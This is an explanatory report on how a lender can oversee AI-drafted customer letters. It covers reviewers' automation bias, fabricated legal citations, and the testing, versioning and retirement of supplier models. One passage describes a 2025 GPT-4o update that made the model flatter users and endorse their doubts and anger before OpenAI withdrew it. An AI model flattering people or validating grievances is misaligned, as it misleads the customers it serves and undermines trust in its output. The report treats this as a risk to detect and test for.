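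The average probably understates the harm from flawed advice, because it includes three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was 28 points. Doctors could also ignore the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. The trial had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals did compare the two, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

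A 2025 simulation is closer than diagnosis to the work of answering letters about fees. Primary-care doctors reviewed drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited and that 75% of them considered the drafts safe. If the lender's staff also caught only a third, about 267 of its 400 wrong letters would go out each month instead of 120.

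Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the generated drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. That is mildly reassuring, but a doctor can shorten a message and leave the wrong dose in it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors noticed.

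Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment didn't involve generated text, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high rate for a product on sale, so these percentages can't be used to predict how reviewers at a hospital or a lender would perform.

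### The same mistake at 2% and 35%

Some studies report much smaller effects, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw advice from a non-chatbot AI tool. In 38 of 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where this mistake was impossible because the expert's initial judgement was wrong or the tool's advice was right.

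In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built that searches medical documents and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, saw the tool's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong. The doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of those in which the tool contradicted a correct answer.

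The lender needs the second kind of figure, the share of wrong letters that reviewers catch, because its formula for errors that get through already includes how often the model is wrong.

### Fewer people reading more code

When a developer submits a proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, a colleague normally reads it before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

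The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
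| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the code they approved silently and found nothing that needed a comment. But code quality is unlikely to have improved at exactly the rate at which reviewers ran out of time.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, called reverts, fell slightly. The steady merge rate doesn't show that the company can do without the lost review, because it means little once reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, since careless review should let in more code that somebody later has to remove. But their share can fall while their number rises. Per developer, reverts rose 1.4-fold and all pull requests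 1.8-fold. At those rates, a team that once made 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 28, and its revert rate would drop from 2% to 1.6%.

Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, that a developer fixed with a new change, or that will only make the code harder to maintain. He and colleagues looked for repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But the rates could have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because people never caught many serious faults, or because the faults have not surfaced yet. A company deciding whether to cut human review further would need to know which explanation is true.

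Reviewers at this company still scrutinised AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Review thinned for all pull requests, which suggests that volume was more of a problem than misplaced trust in AI.

Studies of other organisations have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that humans typically reviewed about 72% of AI-written pull requests, compared with 80% of others. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat its code. Human comments per line of code also declined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull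 requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

Some projects appear to choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of agents' bug fixes. The typical project, however, merged almost nothing without review. Skipping review of changes to tests is reasonable only up to a point, because a badly written test can hide a fault in the code it is supposed to check.

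### Invented cases and a partial refund

Courts provide a long public record of errors that nobody caught in time. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since kept a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the count had passed 2,000 by 17 November 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

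These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database also involve people representing themselves, who have no colleague to check their work. The true number of errors is certainly higher than the number counted. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that courts don't spot every fabrication or mention every one they spot, and that most state trial decisions aren't easy to search.

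A citation should be among the easiest things to verify, since the case either exists or doesn't. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The clerk had caught errors in the first draft, but that review didn't cover the version he filed. The lender could make the same mistake if an employee rejected a letter and the model's second attempt went to the customer without review.

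Large firms with several layers of review can also miss errors in generated work. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic with no formal role in the review, became suspicious when he saw a colleague's name on a book he had never heard of. He knew the field well enough to find the reference implausible. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

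### Why reviewers miss errors

Serious errors are rare in most generated text, so reviewers get little practice at finding them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from generated medical notes, of which 1.47% contained invented material. Evaluators judged 44% of those inventions significant, or about one sentence in 155. The Pakistani trial, by contrast, put errors into half of one group's recommendations. Doctors who see errors that often have more reason to become suspicious, so an ordinary reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors than the trials imply.

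Psychologists have long explained automation bias as a problem of attention. Okumura cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which argues that people stop checking a system partly because other tasks need their attention. This fits the software company, where the number of written comments didn't double when reviewers' load did. Okumura adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found hadn't tested the effect of fluency directly. A good test would give reviewers the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy wording.

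Time pressure may affect the severity of mistakes more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgements in about 7% of assessments with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. With only 38 such mistakes in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency.

Reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. For the lender's staff, a missing offer of help is therefore harder to catch than a wrong fee. *For the record*, a review article on software that writes up medical consultations, similarly says that clinicians can find an omission only by noticing that something isn't there. Review can work very well when clinicians can see the mistake. In a study of speech recognition notes cited in the same article,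 it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Lost practice is the least certain of the explanations. Doctors interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* raised it as a risk, and the article cites a review suggesting that reliance on AI could gradually give doctors fewer chances to use their skills. Neither the interviews nor the review measured a decline in skill. The lender would still be wise to take the risk seriously, because employees who haven't written a fee letter for two years may no longer know what a good one contains, and new employees will never have learned.

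### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore models that are right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without access to GPT-4. Access didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The model scored higher on its own than the doctors did, so they would have done better by always following it than by judging when to follow it.

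In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors made more errors by not adopting the tool's correct answers than by giving up correct answers of their own. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the tool was right, and in 61 of those the doctor didn't adopt the correct answer. By comparison, 17 wrong answers came from doctors who gave up a right one. Deference would do more harm with a less accurate tool.

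Rejecting advice is sometimes reasonable. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were often sceptical because they couldn't see what evidence a model had used, and a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient has good reason to hesitate. For the lender, unnecessary rejection mostly wastes time. An employee who rewrites sound letters from scratch spends eight minutes on each instead of two, and may introduce mistakes. Warnings that make staff suspicious of every draft could therefore waste a lot of time and achieve little. A useful remedy has to make reviewers more suspicious specifically of drafts that contain errors.

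### Linked sources and explanations

Many suppliers now attach sources to their models' answers so that people can check them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations were a useful signal. The tool was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors rating it saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% when they didn't. But doctors who had been right often changed their answer when a source appeared to support the tool's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the tool's answer.

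Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign who saw citations, so the study can't show whether adding them helps. Still, its results make it hard to regard a link as a safeguard in itself. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A reviewer who reads only the passage the model selects may also miss an exception on the next page. For fees, the automatic check against the schedule is still safer.

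Explanations of AI output have had inconsistent effects on how well people catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. The format of the explanation may matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

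### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who forms her own judgement before seeing the model's answer has something to compare it with. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model gave either the first opinion or the second. Both groups of doctors did better than doctors using conventional resources. This result supports using the model in either order, but it isn't evidence that judging first prevents over-reliance.

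Other experiments suggest that recording an answer before seeing the tool's offers limited protection against the tool's errors. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the tool contradicted. Recording the first answer did let the researchers see when doctors changed their minds, which a company could also find useful.

Before showing staff the model's draft, the lender could show them the customer's message and ask them to select the fee in question and mark any sign of hardship. The draft would then appear, with a warning if it didn't match their answers. Asking staff to write a full letter first would remove the reason for using the model. This shorter check might take 20 seconds a letter, or about 56 hours a month for 10,000 letters. It is meant to catch omissions, which reviewers find hardest to spot, but the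 lender would need to try it on some letters and compare the results before assuming it works.

### Flags and second readers

In a randomised trial, reviewers did better when they were warned about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

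The interval is wide, and because the doctors received both cues together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it marked which answers to doubt. It helps only if the checking models don't make the same mistakes as the model that produced the answers. Other models may also detect errors that researchers insert deliberately more easily than natural ones. A green light on a wrong answer could make matters worse, as a convincing citation did.

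None of these trials tested a second human reader. The Louisiana clerk caught what the first person missed, but a single case can't show how often second readers do so. In software, companies increasingly use a model as the second reader, and the usual measure of success is speed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that human-written changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged slightly faster, with about a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. Either better review or more careless review could explain that result. If the lender uses a second reader, it should hide the first reader's decision from her, at least in a trial, and count the errors that only she finds.

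### Planted errors, workload and training

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert, and a lender could similarly plant letters containing errors among those its staff review. The medical trials planted errors to measure doctors' performance, which showed that the method can estimate a catch rate, but they didn't test whether regular planted errors make reviewers more careful. If the lender planted 50 such letters and staff caught 35, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of about 13 points either way. Ordinary software would have to stop any planted letter from reaching a customer. Staff should know that the lender does this, because a secret test that affects someone's pay will quickly destroy trust.

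The evidence for workload limits is weaker than one would expect for such an obvious remedy. He et al. show that review became less thorough as volume grew, but they had no comparison group with a cap on reviews. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested a time limit on individual judgements rather than a long day of approvals. The case for a limit rests mostly on arithmetic, such as the calculation that the employee had 54 seconds for each letter. The lender could cheaply run its own trial by randomly assigning staff to review either 60 or 120 letters a day, with the same errors planted in both sets.

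Training is the most common remedy, but the evidence for relying on it alone is poor. The 20-hour course in Pakistan covered critical evaluation, yet wrong advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another Pakistani trial that trained all 60 participants, so it can't isolate the effect of training either. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers still submit fabricated citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and professional courses. Practice on the particular errors a tool makes probably matters more than general warnings about hallucination. For example, the lender could show its staff 20 real letters that had wrongly ignored a bereavement.

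### Review as a deterrent

A defender of human review can accept all these results and still want a person to approve each letter, because review has two benefits that experiments counting missed errors don't measure. Someone who knows that a colleague will read her work may use the model more carefully. Approval also makes it clear who is accountable for a mistake. The judge knew whom to fine for the errors in the Louisiana brief, and the Australian government knew whom to ask for a refund.

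Despite these benefits, the court cases suggest that deterrence has limits. Judges have imposed well-publicised penalties since 2023, but the number of cases has kept growing. Use of AI has grown too, so there might have been far more cases without the penalties. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Deterrence works best on someone who chose to use the model and had time to check its output. The Louisiana lawyer had both the choice and the responsibility. Threatening to discipline an employee who receives hundreds of drafts a day doesn't give her more time to check them, and she chose neither the tool nor the pace.

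Green's criticism applies most directly to companies here. If the lender blames the reviewer for a wrong letter, the head of lending can keep a setup that makes such letters inevitable. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to hold the reviewer responsible for following a workable procedure and the head of lending responsible for showing that the procedure catches enough errors. The head of lending can change the workload, buy better flags or withdraw the tool, so penalising her for failure gives her a reason to make changes that would help.

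## Managing changes to the model and the system around it

Suppose the head of lending runs a trial and finds that her staff catch 70% of wrong letters. That figure applies only to the model, prompt and reviewers she tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may make different mistakes, and staff may catch a larger or smaller share of them. The lender therefore has to manage changes as carefully as it tested the original system.

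When the lender uses a licensed generative model, other companies control several of the things that shape a letter, and they don't always announce their changes. By contrast, the lender's own programmers start most changes to ordinary software. They can compare the old and new code line by line and restore the old version if something breaks.

### What can change

For use B, the replies about fees, the lender should keep track of eight things.

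| What changes | Who controls it | How the lender might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Supplier | Notice of a new version |
| The model behind an undated version name | Supplier | An announcement, or different letters |
| Retirement of a version | Supplier or reseller | Email or web page |
| Safety filters | Supplier | Often only when the tool starts refusing messages |
| Instructions | Lender, for its own prompt; supplier, for any it adds | The lender's records, for its own part |
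| Reference documents, such as the fee schedule | Lender | Its own records, if the team that edits them keeps any |
| Connected tools, such as the customer database | Lender or another supplier | Release notes, or an error |
| The people who use the tool | Lender | Access records |

A model's version name is easy to overlook. Suppliers often sell a model under both a dated name for one fixed version and an undated name, or alias, that they can later point to a newer version. A lender that uses the alias accepts future changes before seeing them. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" will survive the shutdown of its dated version, and which model it would then point to. In other threads there, customers complain that a model changed although they hadn't touched the settings. These complaints are unverified, and a customer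 who used an alias and kept no test results would find them hard to check.

Problems can still arise when the lender uses a dated version of the model. The supplier can tighten a safety filter around it, so that the tool starts refusing messages about stolen cards even though the model is the same. The lender can also fail to record its own changes. For example, its product team may edit the fee schedule without knowing that the letter tool uses it. And if the lender gives the tool to branch staff who have never written a fee letter, human review will probably get worse even though the software hasn't changed.

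### An update in 2023 and a withdrawn one in 2025

Chen, Zaharia and Zou provided the best-known early evidence of such changes in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked GPT-4 for short programs. In March, 52% of the programs ran exactly as written, but in June only 10% did. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked.

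The newer model was arguably better at programming, yet a business that fed its output straight into other software would have seen most of that output fail. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, uses the study as an example of a model update that changes behaviour without any event a customer could have recorded. The researchers could compare the versions because OpenAI still offered both under dated names. A customer who had chosen the March version by its dated name would have had time to adapt.

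A later case shows that a supplier's own tests can miss a problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. It thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that each looked helpful alone.

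A lender that tested only for wrong fees would also have missed the problem, because a letter could give the correct fee and still agree with an angry customer that the fee was unfair. The customer might then quote the letter in a complaint. Employees who used ChatGPT received the update automatically, but a tool set to use a dated version of GPT-4o would not have received it.

### Retired versions

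A fixed version lasts only until the supplier retires it, after which requests to it fail. Suppliers give very different amounts of warning.

| Model and product | Notice | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3, for software developers | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for software developers | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for software developers | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
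| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

Unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nevertheless got three months, and OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT only two weeks ahead, although business customers could keep using it in custom assistants until 3 April.

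Published policies can change as well. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company did not currently plan to retire older models for developers. Ten months later, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire GPT-5. An older copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered six months' notice, with a footnote, while the current *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. A deployer that planned its testing around six months could now have only a third of that time. Deployers that need a particular notice period should get it written into a contract.

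The recommended replacement can also change while customers are testing. OpenAI first named GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By 8 September it was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-5*, an online guide to the model, and by 18 November GPT-6.1 Sol. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol as the replacement on 1 December. A lender that started a three-month test of GPT-5.5 in June would have finished with good evidence about a model OpenAI no longer recommended. It could still have used GPT-5.5, which had no shutdown date at the start of December. An organisation that tests slowly may do better to choose a model with a long remaining life than the newest one.

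Switching to a replacement model usually means changing more than the model's name. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for how much the model reasons before answering, and TecAdmin lists no such setting for its replacements. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a lender whose approval file specifies temperature zero couldn't reproduce the approved configuration in that version. Versions that a customer has trained further on its own data end when the underlying model does, so the customer may need to repeat that training.

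A supplier can withdraw its test tools shortly before it retires a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its testing service and its store of reusable prompts, 11 days before it planned to shut down GPT-5. A customer that kept its test cases and prompts only with OpenAI would have had to move them while preparing to replace the model. It is safer to keep both in ordinary files that work with any supplier.

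For a small lender, the price of a model matters less than the cost of testing it. If each of the lender's 4,000 monthly letters needs 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, GPT-5 mini would cost $7 a month at the prices TecAdmin lists, and its recommended replacement would cost $22. An employee's time for one morning of testing would cost far more.

Resellers set their own dates for withdrawing models. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the German technology company T-Systems, gives 30 November 2026 as the withdrawal date for Claude Opus 5, about four months after the model's launch, although Anthropic hadn't announced its retirement. The lender may also depend on a model without knowing its name. Make, whose software links office programs, warned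 in a notice titled *OpenAI* that automated tasks built on two ChatGPT models would stop running in August 2026. The lender couldn't have identified those tasks from an inventory that listed only "Make".

### A procedure for planned changes

The lender can prepare by giving each complete set-up a number. "B-14", for instance, might stand for one dated model version, one prompt, one set of settings and filters, one fee schedule and one guide for reviewers. Software can store that number with each letter, replacing the separate details the lender already keeps. Any edit, even a corrected comma, creates a new set-up, B-15.

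The lender needs to decide in advance which changes are material, meaning large enough to require fresh evidence and approval, because not every new number justifies a month of testing.

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the prompt | Record it and run 50 test messages |
| New amounts in the fee schedule | Record them, check the amounts in software and run 50 test messages |
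| New model version or rewritten prompt | Run the whole test set, then a parallel run, a staged release and renewed approval |
| New language, group of users or power to act | Reassess the impact and risk tier before testing |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since earlier experiments found that a few typing errors or a different prompt format could change a model's answers. The lender should therefore treat a small change as material if any of the 50 messages produces a new serious error, or if more than two answers change from right to wrong. Those limits are arbitrary, but agreeing on them beforehand stops the owner from dismissing a bad result as unimportant.

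The lender can use a standing test set to compare versions. The set can start with the 300 hidden messages and 100 hardship messages from the original validation, then add 100 messages that later caused corrections or complaints. As before, the team shouldn't tune the prompt to these messages. Replacing some of the ordinary ones every few months helps prevent this, but both versions in any comparison need to be tested on the same set.

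The next step is a parallel run. Both versions draft replies to, say, 400 real messages, but customers receive only the replies from the approved version. Staff compare the drafts without knowing which version wrote each one. At two minutes per extra draft, this takes about 13 hours, and it shows whether the new version works with this month's customers and documents.

The lender can then release the new version in stages, starting with 5% of letters, or 200 a month. A fault that affects one letter in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in those 200 letters. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has only an 18% chance, so the lender still needs the rare cases it deliberately included in the test set. It should also avoid changing the prompt and the model on the same day. A new model may well need a new prompt, but running it with the old prompt first makes it easier to tell which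 change caused a problem.

Rollback means returning to the previous set-up when the new one fails. It is possible only while the old model is still available, which is a strong reason not to switch on the last day. With 60 days' notice, the lender could spend two weeks on tests, two on the parallel run and two on the staged release, leaving 18 days in which it could still go back. Its current supplier gives only two weeks' notice of a new version, so the lender would need a better contract to follow this schedule.

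Restoring an earlier model also doesn't undo the effects of the faulty one. Iyer describes an asymmetry in which a team restores its old model, but the people and systems that used the faulty output have already changed records or sent messages. Restoring B-14 won't recall 200 letters written by B-15. Somebody needs the authority to identify those letters, contact customers and correct their accounts, and that person may not be the engineer who can switch models.

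Finally, the validator approves the new numbered set-up, refuses it or attaches conditions.

### Equal scores with different failures

If the old and new versions each get 480 of the 500 test messages right, both score 96%, but they may fail on different messages. The lender can check for this by comparing the two versions' answers to each message.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
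|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 465 | 15 | 480 |
| **Old version wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The new version repairs 15 failures but introduces 15 others, so comparing the total number of failures would not reveal the new ones. Software engineers call these new failures regressions and use regression tests to look for them. Staff who have learned where the old model tends to fail may look for errors in the wrong places.

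McNemar's test is the usual statistical check for paired results of this kind. It ignores the 465 messages that both versions got right and the five that both got wrong. If neither version were better overall, each of the 30 remaining messages would be as likely to have got worse as to have got better, like tosses of a coin. With *b* answers that became wrong and *c* that became right, the test calculates

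(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (15 − 15)² ÷ 30 = 0

A result of zero means there is no evidence of a difference in overall accuracy. By the usual 5% standard, the 30 changes would have to split at least 21 to 9 to count as evidence of one. By an exact calculation, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, has about a 4% chance of arising by luck. For a split of 20 to 10, the chance is about 10%, which is too high to meet the standard.

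McNemar's test counts every mistake equally, which is its main limitation here. Suppose the 15 repaired letters all had wrong fees, at the assumed $30 of harm each. Of the 15 new failures, ten are also wrong fees, and five are replies to customers in hardship whose messages the model should have sent to staff, at $400 each. The test result is still zero, even though the repairs remove $450 of harm and the new failures add $2,300.

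Testing the hardship messages separately doesn't solve the problem, because five failures in one direction and none in the other have a 6.25% chance of arising by luck, which misses the 5% standard. Releasing the new version on that basis would be a mistake. The test compares the models' average accuracy on messages of this kind, but the lender also needs to know whether the new version reliably mishandles these five customers, which it can check directly.

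The lender could run each of the five messages ten times on both versions. If the new version fails nine times out of ten and the old one never does, the regression is real. If both fail three times out of ten, the original difference was probably luck, and the old version needs fixing too. Grading the 100 replies would take less than seven hours at four minutes each. To assess the other changed answers, the lender can run the old version twice on the same 500 messages and compare the answers. If 12 get worse and 12 get better between the two runs, most of the changes it found between versions may be random variation.

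A rule that forbids every new failure would be too strict. Almost any new model will do worse on something, and the old version's mistakes also harm customers. If the new version had fixed five hardship failures and introduced 15 stiffly worded letters, the lender would be right to switch. In the case described here, it should keep the old version until it has added a safeguard for hardship messages, such as a better filter, and tested it on new examples.

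### Detecting changes that nobody announced

All of this assumes that somebody knows a change is coming. In a July 2026 proposal, Iyer argues that this assumption no longer holds for teams that build and run AI agents. Suppliers update models, outside tools start behaving differently from their descriptions, and long-running agents accumulate stored information that affects what they do next. Iyer wants companies to replace the record of announced changes with a detector that looks for changes in the model, prompts, tools and stored information. A named person would own the detector and could freeze the system when the detector reports a change.

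For the letters, the lender could run a simple check by sending the model 100 test messages every night. If the model normally gets 4% wrong, the lender might set an alarm for nights with nine or more errors. Chance alone would trigger it about once every 50 nights. If an unannounced change doubled the error rate to 8%, the alarm would have about a 40% chance of going off each night, so the lender would usually notice within two or three nights. These figures assume different messages each night. A lower threshold would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who get too many will stop investigating them.

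Average error rates can also fail to reveal the change Iyer worries about most, in which a supplier's update leaves a model's average output the same but makes individual outputs vary more. Other software that expects steady values starts to fail occasionally, and neither team sees anything wrong on its own side. The lender would have a better chance of noticing such a change if its detector also measured the length of letters, the share of refusals and the spread of answers to the same question.

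Iyer's evidence supports the idea only indirectly. Iyer gives three hypothetical types of team 0 to 2 points each for how well their arrangements would detect, contain and escalate a list of invented failures. The team most dependent on AI, paired with software that expects exact values, gets one point out of six in the scenario with more variable output. But those scores follow from how Iyer defined the teams, as Iyer acknowledges, and giving that team owners for three neglected areas removes all five of its lowest scores. Only three engineering managers reviewed the scheme. They mostly recognised the problems, which is some reason to take the list of failures seriously, but Iyer didn't test a detector in a working company.

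The lender should keep its change record as well as the detector, because a detector can show that letters changed on Tuesday, but not why. If the record shows that nobody has edited the prompt, fee schedule or filters since Friday, the supplier becomes the likely cause. Without the record, staff might spend days looking for a mistake of their own. The lender can't stop the supplier from updating its servers, so in practice a freeze means that the lender stops sending letters from the tool and has staff write them, as long as enough of them still know how.

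### Change plans approved in advance

American regulators let makers of medical devices settle some future changes before they happen. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, sets out three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker expects to make;
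- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the results that the device must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, both of each change and of the changes in combination.

If the maker follows the approved plan, it doesn't need a new FDA submission for each of those changes. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as it still finds an agreed share of strokes. The company couldn't use the plan to start selling the software to detect tumours, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

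The lender could write a similar plan for use B. The plan might allow any change to a fee amount that passes an automatic check, and any small prompt edit that passes the 50-message test, without further approval. Adding a language or the power to issue refunds would fall outside the plan. The main benefit is that the lender sets its thresholds before it sees any results. Staff will be tempted to accept a replacement model that narrowly fails when the current one retires in ten days.

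The comparison is imperfect because the maker of a medical device chooses its own changes and can describe them, while the lender doesn't know what its supplier will alter next. A plan covering "any new version from our supplier" would be far broader than the limited and specific changes the FDA recommends. The lender can therefore agree on the test and the pass mark for a new model in advance, but should still require the validator's decision. Its plan would also lack the outside scrutiny that gives the FDA's approval its value, unless the lender's auditor or examiner reads it.

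### What to ask of a supplier

Existing suppliers may add AI functions, modify the underlying model or introduce agents without a matching change to their contracts, according to the National Law Review. It suggests that banks consider a contract addendum covering material changes, incident reports, audit rights and other AI companies the supplier relies on. Mayer Brown also recommends that any expansion of an agent's access, autonomy or connections to other systems go through change control, though the OCC does not require this.

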